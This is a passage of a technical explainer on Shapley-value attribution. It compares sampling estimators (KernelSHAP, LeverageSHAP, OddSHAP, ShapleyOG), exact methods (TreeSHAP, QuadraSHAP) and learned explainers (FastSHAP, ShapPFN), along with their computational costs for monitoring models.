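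where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The formula for w gives the empty and full coalitions an infinite weight, so, as Sarpong and Commey explain, the regression must match those two values exactly. The scores therefore satisfy efficiency. Some programs use a very large weight instead, such as the million that Aanes uses.

In the three-variable example, the other six coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. The Shapley values 2, 0.25 and 0.25 reproduce v({x1}) and v({x2, x3}) exactly and differ from the other four values by 0.25 each, so the unweighted squared errors sum to 0.25. Scores of 2, 0.5 and 0, which give the whole joint effect to x2, would double that sum.

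To see why the regression always returns the Shapley values, consider moving a little of the score from variable j to variable i. This keeps the total fixed and changes the fit only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. At the minimum, such a move cannot reduce the error, which requires

φᵢ − φⱼ = weighted average, over all T without i and j, of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})

with weights proportional to w(|T| + 1). Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same average, with weights |T|! (M − |T| − 2)! / (M − 1)!, which are also proportional to w(|T| + 1). The regression scores and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences and the same total, so they are equal. In the example, φ₁ − φ₂ is the average of 2 and 1.5, or 1.75, which matches 2 − 0.25. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a longer proof through a series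 of lemmas.

The full regression uses every coalition, so it saves no evaluations. KernelSHAP instead fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions. If v is additive, the scores are exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine them. Otherwise, the error depends on how far v is from additive. Unlike permutation sampling, KernelSHAP has a small bias in finite samples.

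### Which coalitions to sample

KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to w, which favours very small and very large ones. With 13 variables, about 35% of the draws go to coalitions of 1 or 12 variables. Only 26 such coalitions exist, yet they would receive about 450 of 1,300 draws. The SHAP library reduces this repetition by evaluating every coalition of a given size when the budget allows it.

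*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* proposes LeverageSHAP, which draws a size uniformly from 1 to M − 1 and then a random coalition of that size. This samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly each data point can influence a regression. Statisticians often sample this way when data points are hard to observe. The paper proves that every coalition of size s has a score of 1/C(M, s), so LeverageSHAP doesn't need to compute 2^M scores. The scores for each size sum to 1, so every size gets an equal share of the draws. The regression reweights the sampled coalitions to correct for the changed probabilities.

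For a fixed probability of failure, the method is guaranteed to keep the summed squared error below εγ times the sum of the squared true scores if it uses on the order of M log M + M/ε evaluations. The factor γ measures how badly an additive function fits v. It is zero for an additive v and about 0.06 in the three-variable example, and its median was between 0.14 and 0.40 on four data sets with 4 to 12 variables. The square-root law still applies, because ε shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of evaluations.

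In tests on eight data sets, with 5 to 160 evaluations per variable, LeverageSHAP's squared error averaged half that of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. On NHANES, a health-survey data set, it was only about 25–30% lower. A simpler change, pairing each coalition with its complement, reduced LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting.

### Why pairing works

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement, the set of all variables outside it. With six variables, drawing {1, 2} means also evaluating {3, 4, 5, 6}. Practitioners knew this helped before anyone had a general explanation. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) trace the gain to a symmetry in the Shapley formula.

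Write S′ for the complement of S. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when S′ replaces S, and an even part, which stays the same:

v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(S′) ] / 2

v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(S′) ] / 2

In the Shapley formula for variable i, each coalition that contains i has a positive weight, and its complement has a negative weight of the same size. Grouping the terms in pairs gives

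φᵢ = Σ over all S containing i of [ (|S| − 1)! (M − |S|)! / M! ] × [ v(S) − v(S′) ]

The even part cancels out of every difference v(S) − v(S′), so only the odd part affects the scores. A two-variable example confirms this.

| Variables kept | v | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| x1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| x2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| x1, x2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Under v, x1 adds 4 when it joins first and 8 when it joins second, so its score is 6. Under the odd part it adds 6 both times, so its score is 6. Under the even part it adds −2 when it joins first and 2 when it joins second, so its score is 0. The same calculation for x2 gives scores of 4, 4 and 0.

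In this example, v is not additive but its odd part is, because x1 always adds 6 to it and x2 always adds 4. The odd part is also additive with more variables, as long as no interaction involves more than two of them. In an ordinary KernelSHAP sample, an additive function cannot fit the even part, and the resulting errors distort the scores differently in each sample. In a paired sample, those errors are equal for S and S′, so they cancel exactly.

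Paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact for models with only pairwise interactions, once it has enough pairs. Two pairs are enough for the three-variable model 2·x1 + x2·x3. The pair {x1} and {x2, x3} gives φ₁ − φ₂ − φ₃ = v({x1}) − v({x2, x3}) = 1.5, and since the scores sum to 2.5, φ₁ must be 2. The pair {x2} and {x1, x3} gives φ₂ = 0.25 in the same way, which leaves 0.25 for φ₃. With the empty and full coalitions, this takes six evaluations instead of eight.

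Pairing also halves the number of independently drawn coalitions, so it is not guaranteed to help. But in tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, paired sampling was more accurate than unpaired sampling on every data set.

### Surrogates with interactions

Interactions among three or more variables can leave an error that pairing does not remove. Later estimators reduce this error with surrogate models that can represent such interactions.

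Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit boosted decision trees to the sampled coalition values. The inputs to these trees are not the original data but M yes/no indicators of which variables the coalition contains. Computing the trees' exact Shapley values takes no further evaluations of v. Their method, RegressionMSR, then corrects for the trees' imperfect fit. By additivity,

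score under v = score under the trees + score under (v − trees)

and the sampled coalitions provide an estimate of the last term. The better the trees fit, the smaller the variance of this correction.

Trees usually fit the coalitions they were trained on better than others, so a correction computed on those same coalitions understates their error. Cross-fitting avoids this bias by training the trees on some coalitions and measuring their errors on the rest. Witter and colleagues report errors up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than with LeverageSHAP. With few evaluations, the trees have too little training data and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

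*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) keeps the regression but adds terms for interactions, such as one that applies only when x1, x2 and x3 are all present. It then divides each fitted interaction equally among its members. In a paired sample, adding every pairwise term leaves the scores unchanged, because pairing has already accounted for them, so the improvement starts with triples. The regression needs more evaluations than terms, and there are 560 triples of 16 variables and 166,650 of 101 variables. Computing time also grows with the square of the number of terms.

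OddSHAP makes this approach practical for more variables by fitting only a selection of the terms that can affect the scores:

1. Evaluate a paired sample of coalitions.
2. Fit boosted trees to the sample and use them to find the largest interactions among an odd number of variables.
3. Fit a regression with those interactions and the M single variables, then compute its Shapley values.

Each term in the regression is +1 or −1, depending on whether the coalition contains an even or odd number of the variables in a given group. The term changes sign when the coalition is replaced by its complement only if the group has an odd number of members, so OddSHAP can leave out all groups of two or four. It allows one term for every ten evaluations. With 79 variables and 5,864 evaluations, the regression has terms for the 79 single variables and 508 interactions, chosen from 79,079 triples and many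 larger groups. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per variable, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' scores.

### The OddSHAP benchmark

Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with other estimators on eight models with 14 to 101 variables. They explained 30 predictions from each model, using about 100 coalition evaluations per variable. Two of the models are neural networks, the language model DistilBERT and the image model ViT16, and the other six are boosted trees. The table gives OddSHAP's mean squared error and the other estimators' errors as multiples of it.

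| Model | M | Evaluations | OddSHAP's error | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,400 | 670 | 25 |
| ViT16 | 16 | 1,705 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 | 8 | 71 |
| IL60 | 60 | 5,521 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 81 | 16 | 6 |
| CG60 | 60 | 5,521 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 | 4 | 12 |
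| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 60 | 11 | 4 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.13 | 21 | 6 | 4 |

With 5,864 evaluations on NHANES, the mean squared error was 3.5 × 10⁻³ for permutation sampling, 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ for LeverageSHAP and 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ for OddSHAP. The error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so matching OddSHAP would take about 60 times as many, or roughly 354,000. LeverageSHAP, whose error falls at about the same rate, would need around 63,000.

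The conversion does not work in the other direction, because a sixtieth of the budget would be 98 evaluations for 79 variables, too few for OddSHAP to run its regression. The averages also depend on a few difficult predictions. Measured by median error, OddSHAP's advantage over permutation sampling on NHANES is 43-fold instead of 60-fold.

Mean squared errors are comparable only on the same data set, because they are in squared units of the model's output. If a house-price model is changed to predict dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the error in its estimated scores grows a millionfold. OddSHAP's error of 0.13 on Crime therefore does not mean that it did worse there than on NHANES. Dividing the squared error by the sum of the squared true scores removes the units, as in the LeverageSHAP guarantee.

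OddSHAP was less accurate than RegressionMSR on both neural networks and less accurate than PolySHAP with triples on Estate. A method that assumes no interactions among five or more variables had about a seventh of OddSHAP's error on Cancer, but at least 35 times OddSHAP's error on the neural networks.

OddSHAP's largest gains over LeverageSHAP came on the boosted trees, where anyone with access to the trees could compute exact scores without sampling. Neural networks are a more relevant test for most users of these estimators, and on them LeverageSHAP's error was only 1.7 and 2.7 times OddSHAP's.

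### The cost of the background rows

For the six tabular models, each coalition evaluation averaged predictions over 50 background rows, so the 5,864 evaluations on NHANES took about 293,000 predictions. With that many predictions, permutation sampling can complete about 73 orders of the variables if it uses all 50 rows at every step, or about 3,665 if it uses one random row per order.

If using one row triples the variance per order, as it did for x2, the larger number of orders still reduces the squared error about 17-fold. OddSHAP's advantage would then shrink from 60-fold to less than fourfold. The true figure for NHANES depends on how much its scores vary between rows. The two neural networks used a fixed baseline, with one prediction per evaluation, so their 13-fold and ninefold gains are real savings in predictions.

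The regression methods could also use one random row per coalition, but this would add noise to the values they fit. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* tests the effect of such noise. LeverageSHAP outperformed the optimised KernelSHAP at low and moderate noise levels, but the two performed about equally once noise dominated the error.

For the Boston Housing model, the 10,530 predictions needed for reversed pairs of orders are enough for only 26 coalition evaluations that each use all 405 training rows.

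None of these estimators removes the need for background data. Fumagalli and colleagues note that PolySHAP, like most estimators, works with any definition of v, whether it uses a baseline, marginal values or conditional values. The user still has to supply the baseline, the background rows or the conditional distribution, and a better estimator only approximates the resulting scores more closely.

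Suppose the choice of background rows gives a score a standard error of 10%, and sampling coalitions adds an independent standard error of 5%. The combined standard error is 11.2%, and a perfect estimator would reduce it only to 10%. A better estimator also could not have stabilised the ten-variable loan rankings of Hwang and colleagues, because they had already evaluated every coalition.

### How the requirement grows with M

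The regression approach also has better worst-case guarantees than permutation sampling, for which the number of evaluations needed to limit the summed squared error grows slightly faster than M². For the same error measure and a bounded v, *Adalina* proves that an unbiased version of KernelSHAP needs on the order of (M log M / ε²) × log(1/δ) evaluations, where δ is the accepted probability of an error above ε. The paper's own method removes the log M factor.

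*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these estimators have a mean squared error of approximately V/T, where T is the number of coalition evaluations and V depends on how the estimator draws coalitions and how well its surrogate fits v. For a given M, the approximation becomes accurate as T grows, but this could in principle require an impractically large T.

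Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, on the order of M log⁴ M evaluations are enough for the error formula to hold for KernelSHAP, and M log² M for LeverageSHAP. The constant factors are unknown, but going from 10 to 100 variables multiplies these numbers by 160 and 40. Using this many evaluations does not by itself guarantee any particular accuracy. Liu and colleagues also use the formula to design an estimator, EASE, which chooses its sampling probabilities from a pilot sample and its surrogate to make V small.

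Error bars are harder to obtain for regression than for permutation sampling, because every evaluation in a regression affects every score. Aanes estimates the error of a paired KernelSHAP by resampling the evaluated coalitions with a version of the bootstrap for sampling without replacement. In two simulations, this version performed at least as well as an existing bootstrap of the same kind.

### Adaptive selection and its overhead

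All the estimators in the benchmark table choose coalitions without considering which variables earlier evaluations have shown to matter. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, June 2026) uses earlier results to choose the next coalition. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts every coalition value and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program uses these to calculate which evaluation should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, runs it, and updates the surrogate.

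ShaplEIG is meant for evaluations that require a lot of computation, such as retraining a model, because refitting the surrogate after each one is slow. A run with 2,048 evaluations takes up to 23 hours, not counting the evaluations themselves.

In November, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) presented a faster version of ShaplEIG in *ShapleyOG*. It models only the odd part of v, chooses coalitions in pairs, and refits the surrogate only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. In their tests, it was 233 to 1,634 times faster, with about the same accuracy overall. On the 101-variable Crime data, the computing time for 2,048 evaluations fell from 18 hours to less than a minute.

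Across 15 models with 13 to 111 variables, ShapleyOG matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. Excluding the evaluations themselves, ShapleyOG's computation took about a minute for 2,048 evaluations and, for the larger models, about 15 minutes for 8,192. When Rundel and colleagues assumed that each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more per evaluation, ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time.

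A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. If 8,192 evaluations with ShapleyOG replace 16,384 with OddSHAP, ShapleyOG saves time overall only when each evaluation takes more than about 0.11 seconds, because the 8,192 evaluations saved must take longer than its extra quarter of an hour of computing.

Many tabular models are well below this threshold of 0.1 seconds per evaluation. With 100 background rows, a model that makes 1,000 predictions a second takes 0.1 seconds per evaluation, and one that makes 10,000 takes 0.01 seconds. At the faster speed, running more evaluations with a simpler estimator takes less time than choosing them carefully. Adaptive selection is better suited to large neural networks and slow simulations.

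For the fastest models, OddSHAP's own computing time can matter. Its regression time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, because the number of terms grows too. With a fixed baseline and 10,000 predictions a second, 5,864 evaluations take 0.6 seconds, while the regression alone involves about a billion multiplications and the program must also fit the trees. Permutation sampling needs little computation beyond the predictions, so for a fast model with many background rows, sampling orders in reversed pairs, with one background row per pair, may still be quickest.

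## Can the model's structure or advance training remove the cost?

Monte Carlo estimation has to repeat its sampling for every input. An algorithm that uses the model's formula or tree structure can compute exact scores without sampling. For other models, a developer can train a second network in advance to output approximate scores in a single pass. That training sometimes takes hours, and the network's scores may be wrong for inputs unlike its training data.

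### The closed form for linear models

Take the linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M, and let μⱼ be the average of variable j over the background rows. Averaging a linear model over the background rows replaces each absent variable with its average, so the marginal value function is

v(S) = β₀ + Σ of βⱼxⱼ over j in S + Σ of βⱼμⱼ over j outside S

When variable i joins a coalition, only its own term changes, from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ. The marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, and so is any weighted average of it:

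φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

The derivation doesn't assume that the variables are independent. It needs only M averages from the background data, so a million rows are as easy to use as 100, and a vendor who publishes the averages can keep the rows private. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses this formula to study how scores respond when a model's input data shift. The conditional value function doesn't simplify in the same way.

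A user who can only query the model, but knows that it is linear, can recover all the coefficients from one prediction at a reference point and one more for each variable, made after moving that variable alone by one unit. For 13 variables that is 14 predictions, which the user can reuse for every later explanation.

### How TreeSHAP follows the paths of a tree

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe in two main versions, relies on the fact that a tree consults only a few variables on the way to each leaf. If its variables are all 0 or 1, the model 2·x1 + x2·x3 can be written as the sum of two trees. One tree splits on x1 and outputs 0 or 2. The other works as follows:

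- If x2 = 0, output 0.
- If x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, output 0.
- If x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, output 1.

Shapley values are additive, so the algorithm can score the variables in each tree separately and add the results. Variable x1 never appears in the second tree, so it scores zero there.

The interventional version compares the input with one background row at a time. The input (1, 1, 1) and the row (0, 0, 0) differ at both splits of the second tree. The tree reaches the leaf with value 1 only if both x2 and x3 are in the coalition, so each gets half of that value, 0.5. The row (0, 1, 1) matches the input at both splits, so every coalition leads to the same leaf and both variables score 0. Averaging over the two rows gives each variable 0.25. The earlier calculation of this result needed a table of eight coalitions and 16 predictions.

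The same reasoning works for any leaf. Let c be the leaf's value and V the number of variables that send the input and the row in different directions on the path to it. Suppose the tree reaches the leaf only if U of these variables are present and the other V − U are absent. One of the U variables switches the leaf on if it arrives after the other U − 1 but before the V − U. One of the V − U variables switches it off if it arrives after all U but before the rest of its own group. Counting the orders gives

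- for each of the U variables: + c × (U − 1)! (V − U)! / V!
- for each of the V − U variables: − c × U! (V − U − 1)! / V!

M does not appear in these formulas because variables off the path cannot affect whether an input reaches the leaf, and deleting them from a random order leaves a random order of the others. If a tree has a depth of six, each leaf involves at most six variables, even if the model has 1,000.

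The algorithm goes through each tree once for every background row, so its running time is proportional to T × L × B, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and B the number of background rows.

### Counts instead of background rows

Path-dependent TreeSHAP does not need background rows. Each node of a tree can store the number of training rows that reached it. When a split uses an absent variable, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by these counts.

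Doing this separately for every coalition would still take exponential time, so the algorithm goes down the tree once and tracks the share of coalitions of each size that reach each node. It keeps the sizes separate because the Shapley weight depends on size. The running time is at most proportional to T × L × D², where D is the maximum depth, compared with T × L × M × 2^M for going through the coalitions one by one.

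For example, Lundberg and colleagues trained a model with 2,185 variables to predict how long hospital procedures would take. It had 530 trees with a maximum depth of 10, so each tree had at most 1,024 leaves. T × L × D² is then at most 54 million, which a computer can handle easily. With the 200 background rows they used for the interventional version, T × L × B is at most 109 million.

The stored counts summarize the training data incompletely, which can distort the scores. Suppose the tree for x2·x3 was fitted to 100 rows, of which 40 have x2 = x3 = 0, 40 have x2 = x3 = 1, and 10 have each of the two mixed combinations. The table shows the second tree's values for an input with x2 = x3 = 1.

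| Value function | Neither known | x2 known | x3 known | Both known | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Path-dependent | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The variables x2 and x3 have the same role in the model and the data, yet their path-dependent scores differ by a factor of three. When only x3 is known, the calculation requires the share of rows with x2 = 1 among those with x3 = 1, which is 80%, but the root of the tree stores only the share among all rows, which is 50%. A tree that tested x3 first would make the same predictions, but the two scores would be swapped.

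Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP gives equal credit to all the variables in an "and" function, whatever their depth in the tree. Their argument assumes independent variables, for which the counts contain enough information. Sensor readings from one machine are rarely independent, so the interventional version is safer if background rows are available.

### What does a user without the internals lose?

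TreeSHAP needs every split variable, threshold and leaf value, and the path-dependent version also needs the number of training samples that reach each node. A user who can only query the model has none of these. Chen and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which algorithms that work with any model are much slower than those built for one type, and have sampling error.

For small models, the loss of speed is modest. On the 13-variable housing problem, sampling needs about 10,530 predictions, which take seconds. For a larger model, which used 333 variables to predict the progression of kidney disease, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to produce the basic explanations in their paper. The estimate used only one background row and required a standard deviation below 1% of the tenth-largest effect. Two days is slow for interactive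 work but feasible for an occasional analysis, and a less strict target would take much less time.

The user also loses a way to compute scores without background data. Someone who has a tree model's file but not its training data can still compute path-dependent scores from the stored counts. Trees are therefore an exception to Idé and Abe's classification, in which Shapley values always require training data, although the path-dependent scores have the distortion shown in the table.

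One workaround is to log the model's inputs and predictions, fit a tree ensemble to them, and run TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The scores are exact for the ensemble but can be wrong for the original model where the two differ.

Even with full access, the exact scores apply only to the sum of the trees' outputs, which for a boosted classifier is usually the log-odds. To explain the classifier's predicted probability or its prediction error, Lundberg and colleagues combine the interventional version with an approximation. They also used this method in an experiment on monitoring the hospital model.

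### Replacing the coalitions with an integral

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for models that multiply one factor per variable, or add up several such products. In the Cox model from survival analysis, for example, each variable multiplies a patient's risk by some amount. In the simplest case, variable j contributes a factor uⱼ when present and 1 when absent, so v(S) is the product of uⱼ over the members of S.

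Imagine that each variable arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. These times put the variables in a random order, so a variable's average contribution is its Shapley value. If variable i arrives at time t, each other variable has already arrived with probability t, and its expected factor is 1 − t + t·uⱼ. The arrivals are independent, so the expected product is the product of the expected factors. Variable i then multiplies this product by uᵢ, which changes it by uᵢ − 1 times its value. Averaging over all arrival times gives

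φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ [ product of (1 − t + t·uⱼ) over all j ≠ i ] dt

If three variables each double the risk, each has a Shapley value of 7/3, the integral of (1 + t)² from 0 to 1. The three values sum to 7, the increase in relative risk from 1 to 8.

The expression inside the integral is a polynomial in t of degree at most M − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, integrates such a polynomial exactly from its values at M/2 points (rounded up), called nodes. The three-variable example needs two nodes, but a single node at t = 0.5 gives 2.25, an error of less than 4%.

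With 1,000 variables, the exact calculation takes 500 nodes. Mohammadi and colleagues also derive an error bound that the program can use to calculate in advance how many nodes are enough for a chosen accuracy. For an error of at most one millionth in every score at 1,000 variables, the bound gave a median of 4 nodes for kernel ridge regression, 24 for Poisson regression, 30 for naive Bayes and 43 for logistic regression. In hindsight, 14 nodes would have been enough for every input they tested at that size.

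They timed the method on kernel ridge regression, which compares an input with every training row and outputs a weighted sum of products, one per row. The table gives the median seconds per explanation for the method and an earlier exact algorithm, at the same accuracy.

| M | Earlier exact algorithm | QuadraSHAP, ordinary processor | QuadraSHAP, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.171 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
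| 500 | 17.5 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 79.4 | 0.055 | 0.019 |

These runs replaced the factors of absent variables with 1 and used no background rows. In kernel ridge regression, this treats the input as if it matched every training row on the absent variables, which is not the comparison most users want. Marginal scores require a separate calculation for each background row. With 100 rows and the same number of nodes, an explanation with 1,000 variables would take about 5.5 seconds on the ordinary processor.

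The method can handle far more variables if the model is a single product. For a Cox model with 396,065 variables and 30 background rows, it took 0.36 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor.

The logarithm of a Cox model's risk or a Poisson model's expected count is linear, like the log-odds of a logistic regression, so the closed form βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is enough to explain it. QuadraSHAP is useful when the user wants scores on the original scale, or when the model has no linear form, as with kernel methods. It needs the model's individual factors, so it does not help a user who can only query the model.

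### Training a network to output the scores

A learned explainer needs only the model's predictions and a supply of inputs. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a neural network that takes an input and outputs all M scores. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. Draw an input from the data and a random coalition S, using KernelSHAP's weights.
2. Run the explainer on the input to get M scores.
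3. Add the same amount to every score so that they satisfy efficiency.
4. Compare the total score of the variables in S with v(S) − v(no variables), and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.

The training never uses true Shapley values. For each input, the average loss over all coalitions is the KernelSHAP regression objective, which the Shapley values minimise. A flexible enough network that minimised this loss for every input would output the exact Shapley values. In practice, the network also learns from similar inputs, so it can give reasonable estimates after training on only a few coalitions per input.

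FastSHAP works with baseline, marginal or conditional values. By default, Jethani and colleagues first train a separate network to estimate conditional values, so that each coalition evaluation takes a single prediction. Neither this network nor the FastSHAP explainer needs labels. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, FastSHAP still outperformed most other methods when trained on a quarter of the 9,469 training images, and it remained competitive when trained on a tenth.

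On three tabular data sets with 12 to 96 variables, sampling variable orders in pairs, each order with its reverse, needed 200 to 500 coalition evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. With more evaluations, sampling was more accurate, because its error keeps falling while FastSHAP's stays the same. At 10,000 predictions a second and one prediction per evaluation, 500 evaluations take 0.05 seconds. The speed of a learned explainer therefore matters mainly for slow models, large background data sets or very many explanations.

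### Building the scores into the model

Some models produce their own Shapley scores. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) introduced ViaSHAP in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*. This network outputs one score per variable and adds the scores up to make its prediction. A term in the training loss, similar to FastSHAP's, pushes the scores towards the network's own Shapley values. The paper reports that ViaSHAP's scores were more accurate than FastSHAP's on both tabular data and images.

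*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) applies this idea to a pre-trained model of the same kind as TabPFN, producing ShapPFN. On 14 data sets with 4 to 10 variables, ShapPFN took an average of 0.06 seconds to predict and explain 50 rows, whereas KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. ShapPFN's scores had an R² of 0.963 against KernelSHAP's, where 1 means perfect agreement. Without the Shapley term in the loss, R² was only 0.179. The term did not reduce predictive accuracy on the wider benchmark. ShapPFN's average area under the ROC curve was 0.848, the same as for a similar model without built-in scores, although the full TabPFN reached 0.872.

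A few slow data sets raise the average to 610 seconds; the median was 114 seconds, or 2.3 seconds per row. KernelSHAP is also a computationally heavy baseline for so few variables. With ten variables and 150 background rows, evaluating every coalition takes 153,600 predictions, whereas using one variable order and its reverse for each background row takes 3,000. A good sampler would probably remove much of the time difference.

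ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so an operator would have to replace the existing model with it. It also needs labelled examples whenever it makes a prediction, so users without training data cannot use it.

### How many explanations repay the training?

Let C be the training time, s the time to explain one input by sampling, and e the time with the learned explainer. Training saves time overall once the number of explanations exceeds

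N = C / (s − e)

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Jethani and colleagues report that FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train and 0.04 minutes to explain 1,000 images, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain the same number. The break-even point is 694 / 0.454, or about 1,530 images. The table applies the same calculation to Imagenette and ShapPFN. For ShapPFN, C is the extra pretraining time due to the Shapley term, and s is the average over the 14 data sets.

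| Explainer | Training time C | Sampling time s | Break-even point N |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | 694 minutes | 27 seconds | 1,530 |
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 146 minutes | 65 seconds | 135 |
| ShapPFN | 46 minutes | 12 seconds | 226 |

A system that explains ten inputs a day would take five months to reach the CIFAR-10 figure and two weeks to reach the Imagenette figure. If the developer updates the model in the meantime, FastSHAP needs further training. ShapPFN is pretrained once for all data sets, so anyone who downloads the trained model can skip that step.

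Whether advance training saves time depends as much on the sampling method as on the training time. For the housing model, sampling takes between 1.5 and 19 seconds per explanation, depending on the method. An hour of training would save time overall after 2,400 explanations at the faster speed, or about 190 at the slower one.

An explainer trained on precomputed scores must be used many more times before it saves computation overall. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, trained an explainer for a model that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They computed its training targets by sampling 25 random orders per review, which took about three minutes each time, and found that roughly 5,000 reviews, or 125,000 orders, were enough for good performance. The explainer's rankings had a correlation of 0.61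 with the 25-order scores, about the same as the 0.60 from sampling three orders. If each use of the explainer replaces three orders, it must produce nearly 42,000 explanations to save as many orders as were sampled for its training.

### What happens on unusual inputs?

FastSHAP's guarantee covers only inputs that can occur in its training distribution. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) similarly proves that, for an agent that learns by trial and error, a perfectly trained explainer is exact in every situation the agent has some chance of encountering. Neither result constrains the scores for other inputs, so a learned explainer has the least theoretical support on the anomalous inputs that a monitor flags.

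Suppose a pump's temperature always stayed below 70 degrees in the explainer's training data, and the monitored model's output jumps by 26 when the temperature exceeds 90. The explainer's training included no examples of this jump. If its estimates leave out the jump completely, the efficiency correction divides the 26 equally among all the variables. With 13 variables, the scores still add up to the correct total, but temperature gets 2 instead of 26, and each of the other 12 gets 2 that it should not have.

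A large correction can signal a problem if the developer applies the correction only after training, as Beechey and Şimşek do. Jethani and colleagues found that applying it during training as well made the scores more accurate. But training then doesn't push the uncorrected scores toward the right total, so a large correction no longer signals a problem.

Yang and colleagues tested a moderate change in the data by applying their Yelp classifier and explainer to sentences from film reviews. The explainer's correlation with the 25-order scores fell from 0.61 to about 0.50. On Yelp it had been more accurate than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples (0.51), but on the film reviews it was only slightly more accurate than KernelSHAP with 100 samples (0.46). Part of this change may be due to text length, because KernelSHAP needs fewer samples for short texts. The explainer was still over 90 times faster,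 but the researchers advise against using it on data from a new domain without checking it first.

Beechey and Şimşek found a related effect in reinforcement learning. Explainers had larger errors when their training data came from an agent that behaved differently from the one being explained, even after the data was reweighted to compensate.

Film reviews come from a different source but are still ordinary inputs. None of these studies measures a learned explainer's accuracy on inputs that a monitor has flagged, so its error on them could be much larger than a fall from 0.61 to 0.50 suggests.

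One possible safeguard is to identify doubtful explanations and recompute them by sampling. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) estimate an explainer's reliability either by training 20 copies with different random seeds and measuring their disagreement, or by training another network to predict the error. On a census data set, they could keep the mean squared error below 0.003 for the half of the inputs that looked most reliable, compared with an average of 0.014 for all inputs. For the doubtful inputs, they combine the explainer's scores with sampled ones, which can be more accurate than either alone.

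The tests used data of the same kind as the training data. A network that predicts errors may itself fail on an anomaly, and 20 copies can all give the same wrong answer. Training 20 copies also multiplies the training time by 20, which would raise the break-even point for CIFAR-10 from about 1,500 explanations to as many as 30,000.

For monitoring, a simpler rule is to use sampling for flagged inputs and the learned explainer for routine ones. Under this rule, an operator who wants explanations only for flagged inputs would have no reason to train the explainer.

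## When do these costs make attribution impractical for monitoring?

Monitoring covers two tasks. When a system raises an alarm, an operator wants to know which variables contributed to it, soon enough for the explanation to be useful. Operators may also track attributions over thousands of inputs to detect changes in the data or in how the model uses it. No single explanation is urgent in this second task, but the total computation can be large.

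For models with up to a few dozen variables, computing time rarely rules out either task. It becomes a serious obstacle for large models that take a tenth of a second or more per prediction, and for precise explanations of every input in a fast stream. A lack of representative background data can be harder to overcome than computing time.

### Two feasibility tests

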